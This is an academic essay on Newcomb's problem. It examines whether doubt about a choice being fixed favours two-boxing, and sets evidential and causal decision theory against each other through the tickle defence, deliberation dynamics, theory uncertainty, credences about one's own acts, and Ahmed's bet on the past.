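Schwarz's own account of options suggests the same way of estimating m. He compares an agent to a robot that selects a motor command and has to learn what usually follows. The robot may find, for example, that a certain command moves it to the left 80% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it is. An agent that thinks of its attempts this way will expect them to succeed about as often as they have in the past, which for simple movements is very often.

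With a weld, by contrast, everyone leaves with both boxes, so the matching rate is 0 for attempts to take one box and 1 for attempts to take both. When the rates differ, the factor 2m − 1 becomes the sum of the two rates minus 1, which is zero here. The attempt is then no evidence about the agent's act, as the uncertainty argument requires.

An agent may not know whether determinism or something like a weld might fix its choice. Suppose it thinks that 90% of fixed choices are like the weld and that in the other 10% the act always matches the attempt. The factor is then 0.1, and with q = 0.5 and a 99% accurate predictor, trying to one-box is still better by $48,450. Evidential decision theory would support the conclusion of the uncertainty argument only if the agent were about 99.9% sure that a fixed choice is like the weld.

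An attempt can be evidence about the money even when the act is fixed, if the predictor forecasts attempts instead of acts. Suppose the boxes are welded together, so everyone leaves with both, and the predictor, which is 99% accurate about attempts, fills the opaque box for anyone it expects to *try* to take one. Those who try to take one can expect 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, and those who try to take both can expect only $11,000. Trying to take one box is therefore evidence of an extra $980,000, although it has no effect on the act or the money.

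This makes the uncertainty argument much less appealing to one-boxers, because its appeal depended on treating fixed choices as ties. One-boxers care about what an act indicates, and they have no reason to stop caring when the act is an attempt.

### The causal reply

A causal decision theorist can accept every figure in the table and still recommend trying to two-box, because she disregards what trying would reveal about a choice that trying can't affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an act's efficacy in producing good outcomes from its auspiciousness as a sign of them. An agent that finds itself trying to one-box should be pleased, since it was probably fixed to one-box and about to be rich. But if the attempt had no influence on what the agent was fixed to do, it didn't make the agent any richer.

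This is a consistent reply, but anyone who accepts it can two-box without the uncertainty argument.

### The tickle defence

Another reply, known as the tickle defence, is that evidential decision theory itself recommends two-boxing to an agent that knows its own mind. Ellery Eells developed it in the early 1980s. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains the name with an imaginary signal. Suppose you feel a tickle in your little finger if the million is in the box, and feel nothing if it isn't. Once you have checked for the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box, so the tickle is said to *screen off* the choice from the contents.

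Eells thought that a sophisticated agent always has a signal of this kind. If a common cause explains both a rational agent's choice and the prediction, it must influence the choice through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows them therefore already has whatever evidence its choice would provide. Philosophers call this knowledge a metatickle.

For example, suppose an agent notices that it is strongly inclined to take one box, and infers that the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. If its choice would give it no further evidence about the box, the probability is 99% whichever option it takes. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000, so evidential decision theory recommends two-boxing.

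According to the tickle defence, an agent's acts and the predictions are no longer correlated once the agent knows its inclination, so 2*a* − 1 becomes zero in the calculation for attempts. If attempts always succeed, trying to two-box is then better by $1,000, whatever the value of q. An evidential decision theorist who accepts the tickle defence should therefore two-box with or without the uncertainty argument.

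David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise other agents. Some can't tell how strong their desires are until they act, and some are moved by things other than their beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich made the related objection that an agent might know its beliefs and desires but not how they lead to a choice, so the choice could still give it new evidence. Howard Sobel objected that even where the defence leads evidential decision theory to the right answer, it does so for the wrong reasons.

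Huttegger replies to Lewis that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, whether or not real people could follow them. Causal decision theory also demands a lot of an agent, which must weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. The reply is fair when comparing the theories as ideals, but it is less helpful to an agent that is already unsure how its choices come about.

### Would deliberation lead there?

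The tickle defence also assumes that deliberation gives the agent the necessary self-knowledge. Brian Skyrms argued that it might not. In his model, an agent starts with some probability of two-boxing and adjusts it while deliberating, raising it whenever two-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility and lowering it whenever one-boxing does.

With the usual payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the probability that the box is full given one-boxing exceeds the probability that it is full given two-boxing by more than 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 that a one-boxer gives up. Skyrms assumed that the gap between these probabilities shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of taking either option. An undecided agent starts with a large gap, so it moves towards one-boxing. As it becomes more certain, the gap shrinks to 0.001, where the two options are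 equally good and the agent stops, almost sure but never certain that it will take one box. Only an agent that starts out nearly certain of two-boxing ends up certain of it.

Eells answered by adding an urge to reach a decision, which would push the agent out of this state. Huttegger objects that evidential decision theory does not include how much someone hurries or procrastinates, so adding it produces a new theory instead of reconciling the old ones.

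In Huttegger's modified model, by contrast, the gap shrinks because the agent keeps learning about its own attitudes, however likely it currently is to choose either option. The gap therefore continues to shrink when the two options are tied. Huttegger asks why a rational agent would stop thinking at that point, when its choice still seems to carry information it hasn't taken into account.

His example begins with a 90% probability that the box is full given one-boxing and a 10% probability given two-boxing, so the gap is 0.8 and one-boxing is ahead by $799,000. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of reflection halves the gap. After nine rounds one-boxing is still ahead by about $560, but after ten two-boxing is ahead by about $220. The agent may have been moving towards one-boxing until then, but it now starts moving towards two-boxing, and as the gap continues to close it becomes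 certain that it will take both boxes. Huttegger shows that this doesn't depend on the exact rate of learning. If the gap keeps closing and nothing else interferes, an agent that starts out undecided always ends up two-boxing.

But he doesn't claim that the gap always closes. Deliberation can repeat the same steps without producing new information. The agent may also believe that the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent does. In that case, the agent's choice can still be evidence about the box after it has learned everything it can about its own beliefs and desires.

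Huttegger says an agent acts with integrity if its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it accepts. An agent that expects a gap to remain after it deliberates doesn't see itself as acting with integrity, because it thinks hidden factors also influence what it does. Huttegger doesn't think this belief is irrational, but he thinks it puts the agent in the peculiar position of partly making a decision and partly observing itself. He concludes that the two theories conflict only for agents that expect not to be fully effective.

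The uncertainty argument is meant for an agent that may well suspect its act is fixed regardless of its deliberation, and so by something other than its reasons. The tickle defence is more promising when the choice is fixed through deliberation, because the agent's reasons could then be all that the predictor had to go on. Even then, the agent needs remarkable self-knowledge. If, after reflection, it still thinks the million is one percentage point more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing, the expected payoff of one-boxing is $9,000 higher.

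### Doubt about the decision theory itself

An agent that is unsure whether its choice is open may also be unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is correct. Nozick suggested in his 1991 lecture that agents should give weight to both theories. He observed that people's choices in Newcomb's problem depend on how much is in the transparent box, though each theory gives the same advice across a wide range of amounts. People find taking both boxes much less attractive when the transparent box holds only $1, and taking one box much less attractive when it holds $900,000.

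William MacAskill developed this approach in *Smokers, Psychos, and Decision-Theoretic Uncertainty* (2016). An agent can treat doubt about decision theories like other doubts, weighting the stakes under each theory by the probability that the theory is correct. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is better by $979,000 under evidential decision theory, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 under causal decision theory. If c is the agent's credence in evidential decision theory, this approach favors one-boxing when c × $979,000 is greater than (1 − c) × $1,000, so c must be only a little over 0.1%. If the transparent box holds $900,000 instead of $1,000, c must be above about 92%.

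The result for attempts is much the same. At q = 0.5 and m = 1, evidential decision theory favours trying to one-box by $489,000. Causal decision theory favours trying to two-box by $500, if it treats fixed choices as ties. An agent 99% confident in causal decision theory should still try to one-box, because 0.01 × $489,000 = $4,890 is more than 0.99 × $500 = $495. The uncertainty argument relies on a small chance that the agent's choice is open, but here a small chance that evidential decision theory is correct outweighs that argument.

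*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill et al., 2021) extends this reasoning to an agent that cares about others and thinks the universe may contain many agents whose decisions are correlated with its own. Evidential decision theory counts the good done by all these agents in favour of a choice, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the agent itself brings about. The stakes are therefore much higher under evidential decision theory, so the agent should usually follow it even if it thinks causal decision theory is more likely to be correct. This extension doesn't apply to an agent that wants only money for itself, but in Newcomb's problem the difference between the prizes is already large enough for the original reasoning to apply.

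The main difficulty is comparing the stakes across the two theories, because it isn't obvious that $1,000 of causal expected value gives an agent as strong a reason as $1,000 of evidential expected value. Someone could rescale the theories so that each one's preference between the two options counts equally, and the agent would then follow whichever theory it thought more probable. But both theories value the outcomes in the same way, and they assign the same expected values when acts are evidence only of what they cause. That is a good reason to use a common scale, though not a conclusive one where the theories disagree.

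Another objection is that weighting by stakes lets an improbable theory determine the choice if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. An agent with a credence of one in a million in some theory would have to follow it whenever, according to that theory, billions of times more value was at stake. The method also leads to a regress of its own, since an agent can doubt whether weighting by stakes is the right way to deal with doubt. A committed causal theorist can also say that if causal decision theory is true, two-boxing is rational even for someone who doubts the theory.

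These objections make the wager a weak reason to one-box for anyone who rejects the common scale. But a defender of the uncertainty argument can't reject every appeal to small probabilities, since the argument itself may depend on a 1% chance that the choice is open. The defender needs a reason to consider doubt about whether the choice is open while ignoring doubt about decision theory. One possible reason is that an agent has to suppose its choice is open in order to deliberate, but doesn't have to suppose that evidential decision theory might be true.

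## Must an agent believe that its choice is open in order to deliberate?

If an agent must believe that its choice is open in order to deliberate, it can't use the uncertainty argument, which starts from doubt about whether the choice is open. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* repeats the philosopher Dana Nelkin's observation that people on all sides of the free will debate agree that rational deliberation presupposes a belief in freedom. They disagree about what this belief involves. Some say the agent must believe that several acts are possible given the past, while others say only that it must not know which act it will do.

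### Van Inwagen's two doors

Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, quotes Peter van Inwagen's well-known 1983 statement of the more demanding view. According to van Inwagen, anyone who deliberates about whether to do A or B shows by doing so that he believes he can do A and believes he can do B. For example, a man in a room with two doors might believe that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but have no idea which is which. It seems that he can't deliberate about which door to leave by. A determinist is apparently in the same position with every decision, because she believes that the past leaves only one option open.

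Tartaglia (2023) applies a similar idea to Newcomb's problem in *Free will and believing in determinism*. In his dialogue between the spirits of Lady Luck and Fate, a character called Heather can't believe in determinism while she has to choose whether to take one box or both.

If this is right, an agent must set q, its credence that its choice is open, to 1 for as long as it deliberates. Trying to two-box then gains $1,000, and the columns for fixed choices drop out of the table, leaving only the ordinary dominance argument. A defender of the uncertainty argument would also have no reason to consider doubt about whether the choice is open while ignoring doubt about decision theory, since a deliberating agent would have no doubt that its choice is open.

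But belief doesn't always require certainty. Someone can believe that she locked her front door and be only 95% confident of it. If a deliberator needs to believe only in this sense that its choice is open, q could be 0.95, and trying to two-box would gain $950. An agent with slight doubts could then use the argument, but one that thinks its choice is almost certainly fixed could not.

### Pereboom's two conditions

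Tomis Kapitan, Nelkin and Derk Pereboom all reply that deliberation is compatible with a belief in determinism. In their view, the openness that a deliberator needs concerns what she knows about her own future act. Caruso adopts two conditions from Pereboom:

- *Epistemic openness.* For each option, the agent is not certain that it will take it, and not certain that it won't. Taking the option must also be consistent with everything that the agent regards as settled in the context. If it is inconsistent with something settled, the agent must not believe that it is.
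- *Deliberative efficacy.* The agent believes that if its deliberation led it to judge one option best, then under normal conditions it would take that option on the basis of this deliberation. It believes the same about the other option.

A proposition is settled for an agent if the agent believes it and disregards any remaining doubt, for instance when deliberating. The last part of the first condition allows for oversights. A traveller choosing between a morning and an evening train may regard it as settled that she will be at a lunch abroad. She can deliberate rationally until she notices that only the morning train arrives in time.

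A determinist normally meets the first condition. She thinks the past allows only one act, but she knows far too little about the past and the laws of nature to work out which. The man in the room meets it too, since he doesn't know which door is locked, so the second condition, not the first, explains why he can't deliberate. He believes there is one door he wouldn't get through even if he judged it the best way out. The determinist has no such belief about her options. She can think that she would do whichever act she judged best, even though the past has settled which one she will judge best.

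This is a problem for the premise that an agent with a fixed choice gets the same amount whatever it tries. An agent deliberating about the boxes must believe that it would take one box or both, whichever it judged best. It can't also believe both that its choice is probably fixed and that a fixed choice would be the same whatever it concluded.

Suppose an agent is 95% confident that its judgement would lead to the matching act, but only 1% confident that its choice is open. The other 94% must go to cases where deliberation leads to a choice that is already fixed. By the earlier formula, trying to two-box gains $950 if the contents of the boxes would have been the same had the agent concluded otherwise, and loses about $939,000 if the prediction would have been different. The original argument put the gain at $10 because it treated all the cases with a fixed choice as ties.

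A defender could reply that the efficacy condition refers to *normal* conditions, so an agent might believe that its judgement normally leads to the act and still worry about a hidden weld. But determinism is not abnormal in this sense, so the agent would have to restrict the premise to welds and similar obstacles.

Alternatively, the agent could deliberate only about what to *try*. Nelkin notes that the man in the room can still deliberate about which door handle to jiggle. To deliberate about attempts, an agent needs to believe only that judging an attempt best would lead it to make that attempt. It can believe this while doubting that the attempt will succeed. The man, however, has a reason for doubt, because he has been told that one of the doors is locked. An agent that knows only that the predictor is reliable and that determinism may be true has no comparable reason to expect an attempt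 to pick up one box to fail.

*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that Pereboom still hasn't explained why deliberation would be irrational in some cases but appropriate in those he accepts. This objection doesn't save the uncertainty argument, because a determinist who really is like the man in the room can't rationally deliberate about which boxes to take.

### Betty and the neuroscientists

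Caruso begins his own defence by describing how he chose his clothes one morning. He considered the weather, his plans and the people he might meet, while believing that causes beyond his control determined what he would do. He is more certain that he deliberated with this belief than he is of any philosophical argument that it was impossible. An opponent can say that he deliberated irrationally because his beliefs were inconsistent, but Caruso uses Pereboom's conditions to argue that they were consistent.

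In 2018 Yishai Cohen proposed a counterexample. Betty can press a button that gives her $1,000 or another that gives the money to Oxfam. She has debts, but she knows that Oxfam would help people much worse off than she is. She also believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin and, depending on the result, will make her slightly more or slightly less egoistic as she deliberates. This will determine which button she presses, though she doesn't know which. Cohen stipulates that she meets both of Pereboom's conditions, yet he thinks she can't rationally deliberate about which button to press.

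His reason is that Betty can't influence the neuroscientists, and what they do is enough to settle the result. He compares her to Alex, who is watching billiards on television and can't deliberate about which ball the player will pocket. Cohen then changes the cause of Betty's choice in steps, first to neuroscientists who programmed her at the start of her life, then to her community's training, and finally to ordinary determinism. If none of these changes makes a difference, a belief in ordinary determinism also rules out rational deliberation.

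Caruso agrees that the changes make no difference, but he concludes that Betty can deliberate, because an ordinary determinist can. She differs from Alex because the causes of her pressing a button work through her own decision, whereas nothing Alex decides affects the billiard table. Cohen had anticipated an exception for the agent's own decisions and called it ad hoc. That seems too harsh, because whether a result comes about through an agent's decision determines whether there is any point in her thinking about it.

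The example also has an oddity, which Caruso leaves aside. Cohen says that the neuroscientists guarantee which button Betty presses without altering her final judgement about what she has most reason to do. If so, she might judge that Oxfam should have the money and then take it herself. Once she realised this, she could hardly go on believing that her judgement would lead to the act. If the neuroscientists instead work by changing what her deliberation leads her to judge best, her choice is fixed through deliberation, and it is much less obvious that she can't deliberate.

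Caruso thinks determinism rules out the kind of free will a person needs to deserve praise or blame, but he holds that deliberation requires less. On his view, an agent can therefore accept much of what Panickssery says about real choice and still have a decision to make about the boxes.

### Deciding to do what one is certain to do

In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that a person can decide to do something even if she is already certain that she will do it. This conflicts with Pereboom's first condition. In her cases, people foresee that they will do what they have good reason to do. For example, even if someone is certain that she will accept a job, it would be unreasonable for her not to make the decision.

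An opponent might say that this certainty shows she has already decided. Hieronymi therefore considers someone whose best friend confidently predicts that she will adopt a child. She trusts her friend's judgement and believes the prediction, but she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she slowly comes to see them that way, she doesn't need to forget the prediction, and may trust it more.

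Hieronymi distinguishes outcomes that are certain from outcomes that are *impervious* to one's efforts. A patient with a genetic condition might have a 30% chance of developing a terminal illness, and nothing she decides can change that chance. The outcome is uncertain but impervious, so she should plan around it instead of deliberating about whether to prevent it. Accepting the job is certain but not impervious, because it depends on a decision that the person is certain she will make.

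The uncertainty argument assumes that every fixed choice is impervious. For Hieronymi, a future is open if it depends on the agent's decision, and even a choice that the past has settled can be open. If she is right, an agent certain that the past had settled its choice could still decide how many boxes to take, but it would need a different argument to guide its decision.

### Betting on one's own choice

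The uncertainty argument also seems to require that the agent have credences about its own act, and some decision theorists deny that a deliberating agent can have any. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this view. On the weak version, a deliberating agent doesn't give any of its current options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, defended by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, it gives them no probabilities at all. The restriction covers only the present choice. Levi allows an agent to have credences about what it will choose tomorrow, or about what other people will choose.

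Their main argument assumes that credences show up in betting. Someone who will pay up to 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains has a credence of 0.45 in rain. But suppose an agent values act A at 4 units less than act B, and someone offers it tickets that pay only if it does A:

| Price of ticket | Payment if the agent does A | Price divided by payment | Net gain | Worth buying the ticket and doing A? |
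|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 2/3 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 2/3 | 2 | No |

If the tickets were on the weather, either both or neither would be worth buying at the agent's credence, since the ratio of price to payment is the same. When they are on the agent's own options, whether a ticket is worth buying depends on whether its net gain is more than 4. Spohn concludes that an agent has no betting rate for its own options, and therefore no credence in them.

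Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a different version. Suppose an agent prefers two-boxing, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $100 if it two-boxes. It can buy the ticket and take both boxes, so it should accept any price up to $100. If its betting rate is its credence, it is certain that it will two-box. Levi also holds that if an agent is certain it won't perform an act, that act is no longer an option for it. Two-boxing would then be the only option, and a theory of rational choice could never rule out anything an agent was able to do. To avoid this result, Levi denies that the agent should have credences about which option it will choose. He says such credences are useless in deliberation, but doesn't say they would be incoherent.

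Rabinowicz replies that willingness to do two things together doesn't show willingness to do either one alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, an agent that isn't sure it will two-box after buying the ticket won't pay $100 for it. Levi answers that if both acts are really options, the agent has to be certain that it will carry out whichever combination it chooses, so it can't have this doubt.

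Levi's answer may save the calculation, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks a credence about what she will do. Offering someone a betting ticket on her own act gives her a new reason to do it, so the price she will pay is a poor measure of what she expected before the offer. Rabinowicz concludes that credences and betting rates can differ. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), the philosopher James Joyce similarly says that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Joyce adds that causal decision theory doesn't require agents to predict their own acts.

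Spohn also argues that ascribing these credences to an agent is pointless, because they play no part in its choice. Rabinowicz gives two uses for them. A person can save time by not thinking hard about unattractive options that she is unlikely to choose. And in some problems an agent's leanings are evidence about the world. If Death is good at predicting where a man will flee, the more the man leans towards one city, the more likely Death is to be waiting there, and the better the other city looks.

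Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, thinks it is natural to have credences about one's options. A diner deciding what to drink can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and that either is more likely than a shot of petrol. If she had a credence of one half in choosing red wine before deliberating, it would be strange for that credence to vanish when she began to deliberate, since she had learned nothing new.

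### How far the restriction spreads

Hájek also points out that the strong thesis affects credences about other things. Someone who is sure that his twin will choose as he does can't have a credence about the twin's choice without having the same credence about his own. In Newcomb's problem, this applies to the contents of the opaque box. The laws of probability give:

P(one-box) = [P(full) − P(full | two-box)] / [P(full | one-box) − P(full | two-box)]

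If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent with a credence of 0.30 that the box is full must have a credence of about 0.30 that it will one-box, since (0.30 − 0.01) / 0.98 ≈ 0.30. An agent with no credence about its choice therefore can't have a credence about whether the box is full.

Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He reads the story as giving the probability of each choice given each prediction, whereas the agent needs the probability of each prediction given each choice. Suppose 99% of predictions of each kind come true. Given one-boxing, the box is 99% likely to be full if the predictor expects one-boxing half the time, but only 50% likely if it expects one-boxing 1% of the time. The agent therefore needs a credence about the prediction, which would again give it a credence about its own act. But someone could tell the agent directly how often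 one-boxers find the box full. The strong thesis permits conditional credences of this kind, so Levi's objection depends on how the story describes the predictor's accuracy.

The uncertainty argument used s, the agent's credence that its choice is fixed to one-boxing if it is fixed at all. If s is one half and q, the credence that the choice is open, is 0.01, the agent's credence that it will one-box must be between 0.495 and 0.505. The strong thesis rules out credences about the act, so it must rule out s too. Without s, the agent can't work out what either attempt is worth.

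The $10 difference between the attempts remains, however, because it depends only on q. An agent can have a credence about whether its choice is open without having one about which choice it will make, so the strong thesis alone doesn't defeat the argument. Levi's requirement that an agent be certain its choice will take effect is a more serious problem for the argument, because an agent that meets it gives zero credence to a hidden weld or anything else that would stop its choice from having an effect.

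The strong thesis doesn't answer the evidential objection either, because the agent may still believe that if it tries to one-box, it is probably fixed to one-box.

### The deliberator's special position

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, look for what is right in the Levi–Spohn thesis without relying on bets. They compare a deliberator to Miss Marple, who is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. While she thinks over new evidence after lunch, it would be misleading to report her credence as 75%, but she doesn't have a new one yet. Deliberation is likewise a way of updating one's view about what one will do, so a temporary gap in that view should be no surprise.

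Liu and Price find a deeper reason in Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. A person asked whether she believes it is raining normally considers the weather, not her own psychology. Likewise, someone asked what she is about to do normally considers what to do. They imagine a landlady who asks a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is making up his mind, the second question in effect repeats the first. His phone might be able to predict the order, but he is the one responsible for the decision.

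On their view, an agent can remember an earlier credence about its choice, or have a tentative one that reflects how its deliberation is going. But while deliberating, it can't treat its present choice as something to predict from evidence. They think this removes much of the disagreement between Levi and Joyce, since Joyce also says that "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A" is always bad reasoning.

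This applies better to choices fixed through deliberation than to choices fixed by a weld. If an agent's own reasoning will determine how many boxes it takes, asking "Am I fixed to take both?" leads it back to asking whether to take both. But whether someone has welded the boxes together is a question about the boxes, and the agent can consider the evidence for it while deliberating. Liu and Price therefore leave room only for doubts about obstacles such as a weld, and a reliable predictor gives the agent little reason to expect those.

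If Caruso is right about determinism, and Rabinowicz and Hájek are right about credences, an agent can deliberate while giving a probability to every column of the table. The uncertainty argument can then at least be stated in full. But the agent's credences may change as it comes to accept the argument. Suppose that q stays at 0.01 and that an open choice still leaves the box 50% likely to be full. As the agent leans towards taking both boxes, it may come to think that it was probably fixed to two-box, so that s falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The value of trying to two-box then falls from $500,505 to about $15,890, and that of trying to one-box falls from $500,495 to about $15,880. Trying to two-box is still better by $10, but the agent now expects about $485,000 less than it did at the start. A causal decision theorist can disregard this bad news, but must still explain why the fixed cases count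 as ties.

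## Can causal decision theory set aside the cases in which the choice is fixed?

If an agent could decide on the open cases alone, it wouldn't have to explain why the fixed cases are ties. Decision theorists have argued for more than a decade about whether causal decision theory allows this. The trouble is that when the past settles an agent's choice, one of its options is impossible, and it is unclear what an impossible option is worth.

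### Gaps in the table

The table for the uncertainty argument had an amount in every cell because it listed attempts, and a doomed attempt simply ended in the other act. A table that lists the acts themselves has gaps. If the predictor is always right about fixed choices, it looks like this:

| | Fixed to one-box | Fixed to two-box | Open, box full | Open, box empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | – | $1,000,000 | $0 |
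| Two-box | – | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A dash means that there is no outcome to value, not that the outcome has a value of zero. If the past and the laws of nature settle that the agent takes both boxes, there is no possible course of events with the same past and laws in which the agent takes only one.

The philosopher Toby Solomon, in *Causal decision theory’s predetermination problem* (2021), shows how these gaps spread to the whole calculation:

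1. An agent can rationally give some credence to the past having already settled its choice.
2. If the past has settled that the agent will two-box, one-boxing is inconsistent with that state, so the combination has no utility.
3. Causal decision theory weights any state that the agent can't influence by its unconditional probability. The agent can't influence the past, so the impossible combination keeps a positive weight when the agent evaluates one-boxing.
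4. A sum that includes a positive weight multiplied by an undefined utility is itself undefined.

One-boxing therefore has no expected utility, and neither does two-boxing, because the agent may be fixed to one-box. Causal decision theory then recommends nothing. Even a credence of one in a million that the choice is fixed is enough to cause this problem.

The obvious remedy is to give impossible combinations of act and state no weight. This works for ordinary facts about the future. If nothing has settled the choice, one-boxing would make "the agent will two-box" false, so that state gets no weight when the agent evaluates one-boxing. But the agent can't change the past, as two-boxers themselves say about the contents of the opaque box. If an act can reduce the weight of a past state that conflicts with it, two-boxers have to explain why one-boxing can't also reduce the weight of the possibility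 that the opaque box is empty.

Causal theorists often test a choice by asking what a better-informed friend would think of it. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow (2021) describes two boxes that each hold $100 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take the left one, and $10 if it expected the agent to take the right one. Evidential decision theory permits paying $80 to take the left box, because taking it is evidence that both boxes hold $100. A friend who could see $100 in both would think the $80 wasted.

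But suppose that the friend also knows the whole past and the laws, and that the laws are deterministic. She can work out what the agent will choose, and her knowledge rules out the other choice, so she has only one value and can't compare the options. If a good choice is the one that such a friend would prefer, an agent that believes in determinism can't make sense of what a good choice would be. Solomon treats this as a challenge that causal decision theory can meet, though only by giving something up. This is more cautious than concluding that the theory is only for people who reject determinism.

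### Three ways to fill the gaps

He finds three possible responses:

- *Assume openness.* While deciding, the agent treats its choice as open, whatever the evidence. The columns with gaps disappear. The cost is that the agent acts on an assumption it may have good reason to disbelieve.
- *Drop impossible pairs.* The agent gives no weight to an act combined with a state that rules it out, and shares the missing weight among the other states. The cost is that the usual reasoning no longer guarantees two-boxing.
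- *Count impossible outcomes.* The agent asks what *would* happen if it did the act that the past had ruled out, and enters the answer in the gap. Solomon thinks this is the most natural reading of David Lewis's theory. The cost is bad advice in a series of bets that Arif Ahmed devised.

Dropping impossible pairs can change the advice in Newcomb's problem. Take an agent that is 1% confident its choice is open. If the choice is fixed, it is equally likely to be fixed to either act, and if it is open, the box is 50% likely to be full. To evaluate one-boxing, the agent drops the possibility that it is fixed to two-box and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The probability that the box is full is then (0.005 + 0.495) / 0.505, or about 99%. To evaluate two-boxing, it drops the possibility that it is fixed to one-box, and the probability is 0.005 / 0.505, or about 1%. One-boxing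 is worth about $990,100 and two-boxing about $10,900. The agent reaches the evidential answer without setting out to treat its act as evidence. If both 50% assumptions stay the same, two-boxing is worth more only if the agent is more than 99.8% confident that its choice is open.

Solomon notes that the agent could instead move the missing weight only to states in which the predictor expected the same thing. The box is then equally likely to be full whichever act the agent evaluates, so two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more. But the agent needs a reason to move the weight this way, and the obvious one is that taking a box has no effect on what is in it, which is the ordinary causal argument again.

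### Betting on the Past

The best-known of Ahmed's bets appears in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Billy tells Suzie that he has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition, P, written on it. She must take one of two bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world determined that she would now take Bet 2. P is about the past, so she can't influence whether it is true. Bet 1 pays $9 more whether or not P is true. Causal decision theory therefore recommends Bet 1.

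Suppose Suzie is certain that determinism is true. If she takes Bet 1, the past can't have determined that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Under causal decision theory, she should take Bet 1, which she is certain to lose, instead of Bet 2, which she is certain to win. Ahmed concludes that the theory is false.

The bet resembles Newcomb's problem, with Bet 2 in the place of one-boxing. But a two-boxer could get $1,001,000, because the predictor may have made a mistake. Suzie could win $10 from Billy only by taking Bet 1 after the past had determined that she would take Bet 2, which is impossible.

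### The uncertainty argument applied to the bet

Suzie might instead be unsure whether her choice is fixed. The following calculation is not Ahmed's, but it shows what the uncertainty argument would tell her to do. As before, q is her credence that her choice is open. If it is open, nothing determined that she would take Bet 2, so P is false. In his slides for a 2018 talk, Solomon (2018), in *Decision*, lays out the bet with three states, leaving gaps for the impossible combinations:

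| | Fixed to Bet 2 (P true) | Fixed to Bet 1 (P false) | Open (P false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | – | −$1 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | – | −$10 |

According to the uncertainty argument, what Suzie tries to do makes no difference if her choice is fixed, and if it is open, Bet 1 loses $9 less. She should therefore try to take Bet 1 whenever q is above zero, for an expected gain of q × $9.

An evidential decision theorist gets a different answer. Assume that neither bet is evidence about whether the choice is open. Bet 1 is then certain to lose $1. Bet 2 wins $1 with probability 1 − q and loses $10 with probability q, so it is worth 1 − 11q dollars. This is better than −1 if q is below 2/11, or about 18%:

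| Credence that the choice is open (q) | Evidential value of Bet 1 | Evidential value of Bet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.01 | −$1.00 | $0.89 |
| 0.10 | −$1.00 | −$0.10 |
| 0.50 | −$1.00 | −$4.50 |
| 1 | −$1.00 | −$10.00 |

Suppose 100 people face the bet and only one of them has an open choice. If they all take Bet 2, they win $89 in total. If they all take Bet 1, they lose $100 in total. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist could say that two-boxers who got $1,000 had done as well as they could, because their opaque boxes were empty. That defence is harder to accept here. The causal theorist can say only that the 99 people whose choice was fixed to Bet 1 would each have lost $10 if they had taken Bet 2 and P had still been false, but that combination is impossible for them.

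An agent that sets the fixed cases aside can go wrong in the bet on P. P is true only in those cases, so the agent decides how to bet on P by assuming that P is false. Solomon notes that the predetermination problem arises whenever an agent's choice might be fixed and something the agent cares about depends on whether the choice is fixed.

### Is Ahmed's bet misleading?

Schwarz doesn't share Ahmed's intuition about this bet. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he complains about the wording of a version in which P is the proposition that the past is such as to cause the agent to lower her hand. If the past causes her to lower it, she does lower it, so it isn't clear that P is outside her control.

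Sandgren and Williamson avoid this difficulty by having P specify a particular past state of the universe and a particular set of laws, which the agent knows would together lead her to take Bet 2. Her choice doesn't affect whether the universe was ever in that state under those laws. This wording also makes the causal answer look less absurd, since she can no more affect P than she can affect the contents of the opaque box. It is still awkward that she would choose Bet 1 partly for a $10 prize she knows she can't win.

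Schwarz does share Ahmed's intuition about a related bet on the laws of nature. He explains the underlying problem in *Decision-making under determinism*. An agent controls neither the past nor the laws, so it seems the agent should hold both fixed when considering a different act. But deterministic laws and the past together entail what the agent will do, so the agent can't hold both fixed and still suppose that it acts differently. Ahmed assumes that causal decision theory holds the past fixed and lets the laws vary.

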